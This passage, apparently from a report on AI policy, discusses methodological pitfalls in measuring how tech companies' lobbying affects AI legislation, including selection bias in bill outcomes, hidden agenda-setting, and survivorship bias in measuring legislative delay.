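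Even that comparison could mislead, because companies lobby mainly against bills that might pass. If only half of those bills would have failed without any lobbying, a failure rate of 90 percent would be evidence of a large influence. Researchers would have to compare bills with similar prospects, such as those that had reached the same stage in legislatures controlled by the same party.

Studies of industry influence would also have to look beyond bills. A list of bills would omit Britain's promised law on frontier AI, because ministers never introduced it. Party manifestos, committee recommendations and leaked drafts would capture some proposals that died early. Agenda-setting, the channel named most often by experts in the study by Wei and colleagues, would still be hard to detect, since it works best when nobody makes the unwelcome proposal at all. Wei and colleagues also report that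 many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public, so a study based on published letters would record some of their positions wrongly.

Measurements of delay need the same care, because counting only the bills that passed can make a legislature look faster than it is. Suppose one AI bill becomes law after six months, another after 12, and a third is still waiting after 24. The two that passed took nine months on average, but the average for all three is at least 14. To find out whether legislatures are unusually slow on AI, researchers would need to include unfinished bills and compare AI bills with bills of similar length and complexity on other subjects. Comparing AI bills that companies fought with similar ones they left alone would help separate industry obstruction from the ordinary slowness of lawmaking.
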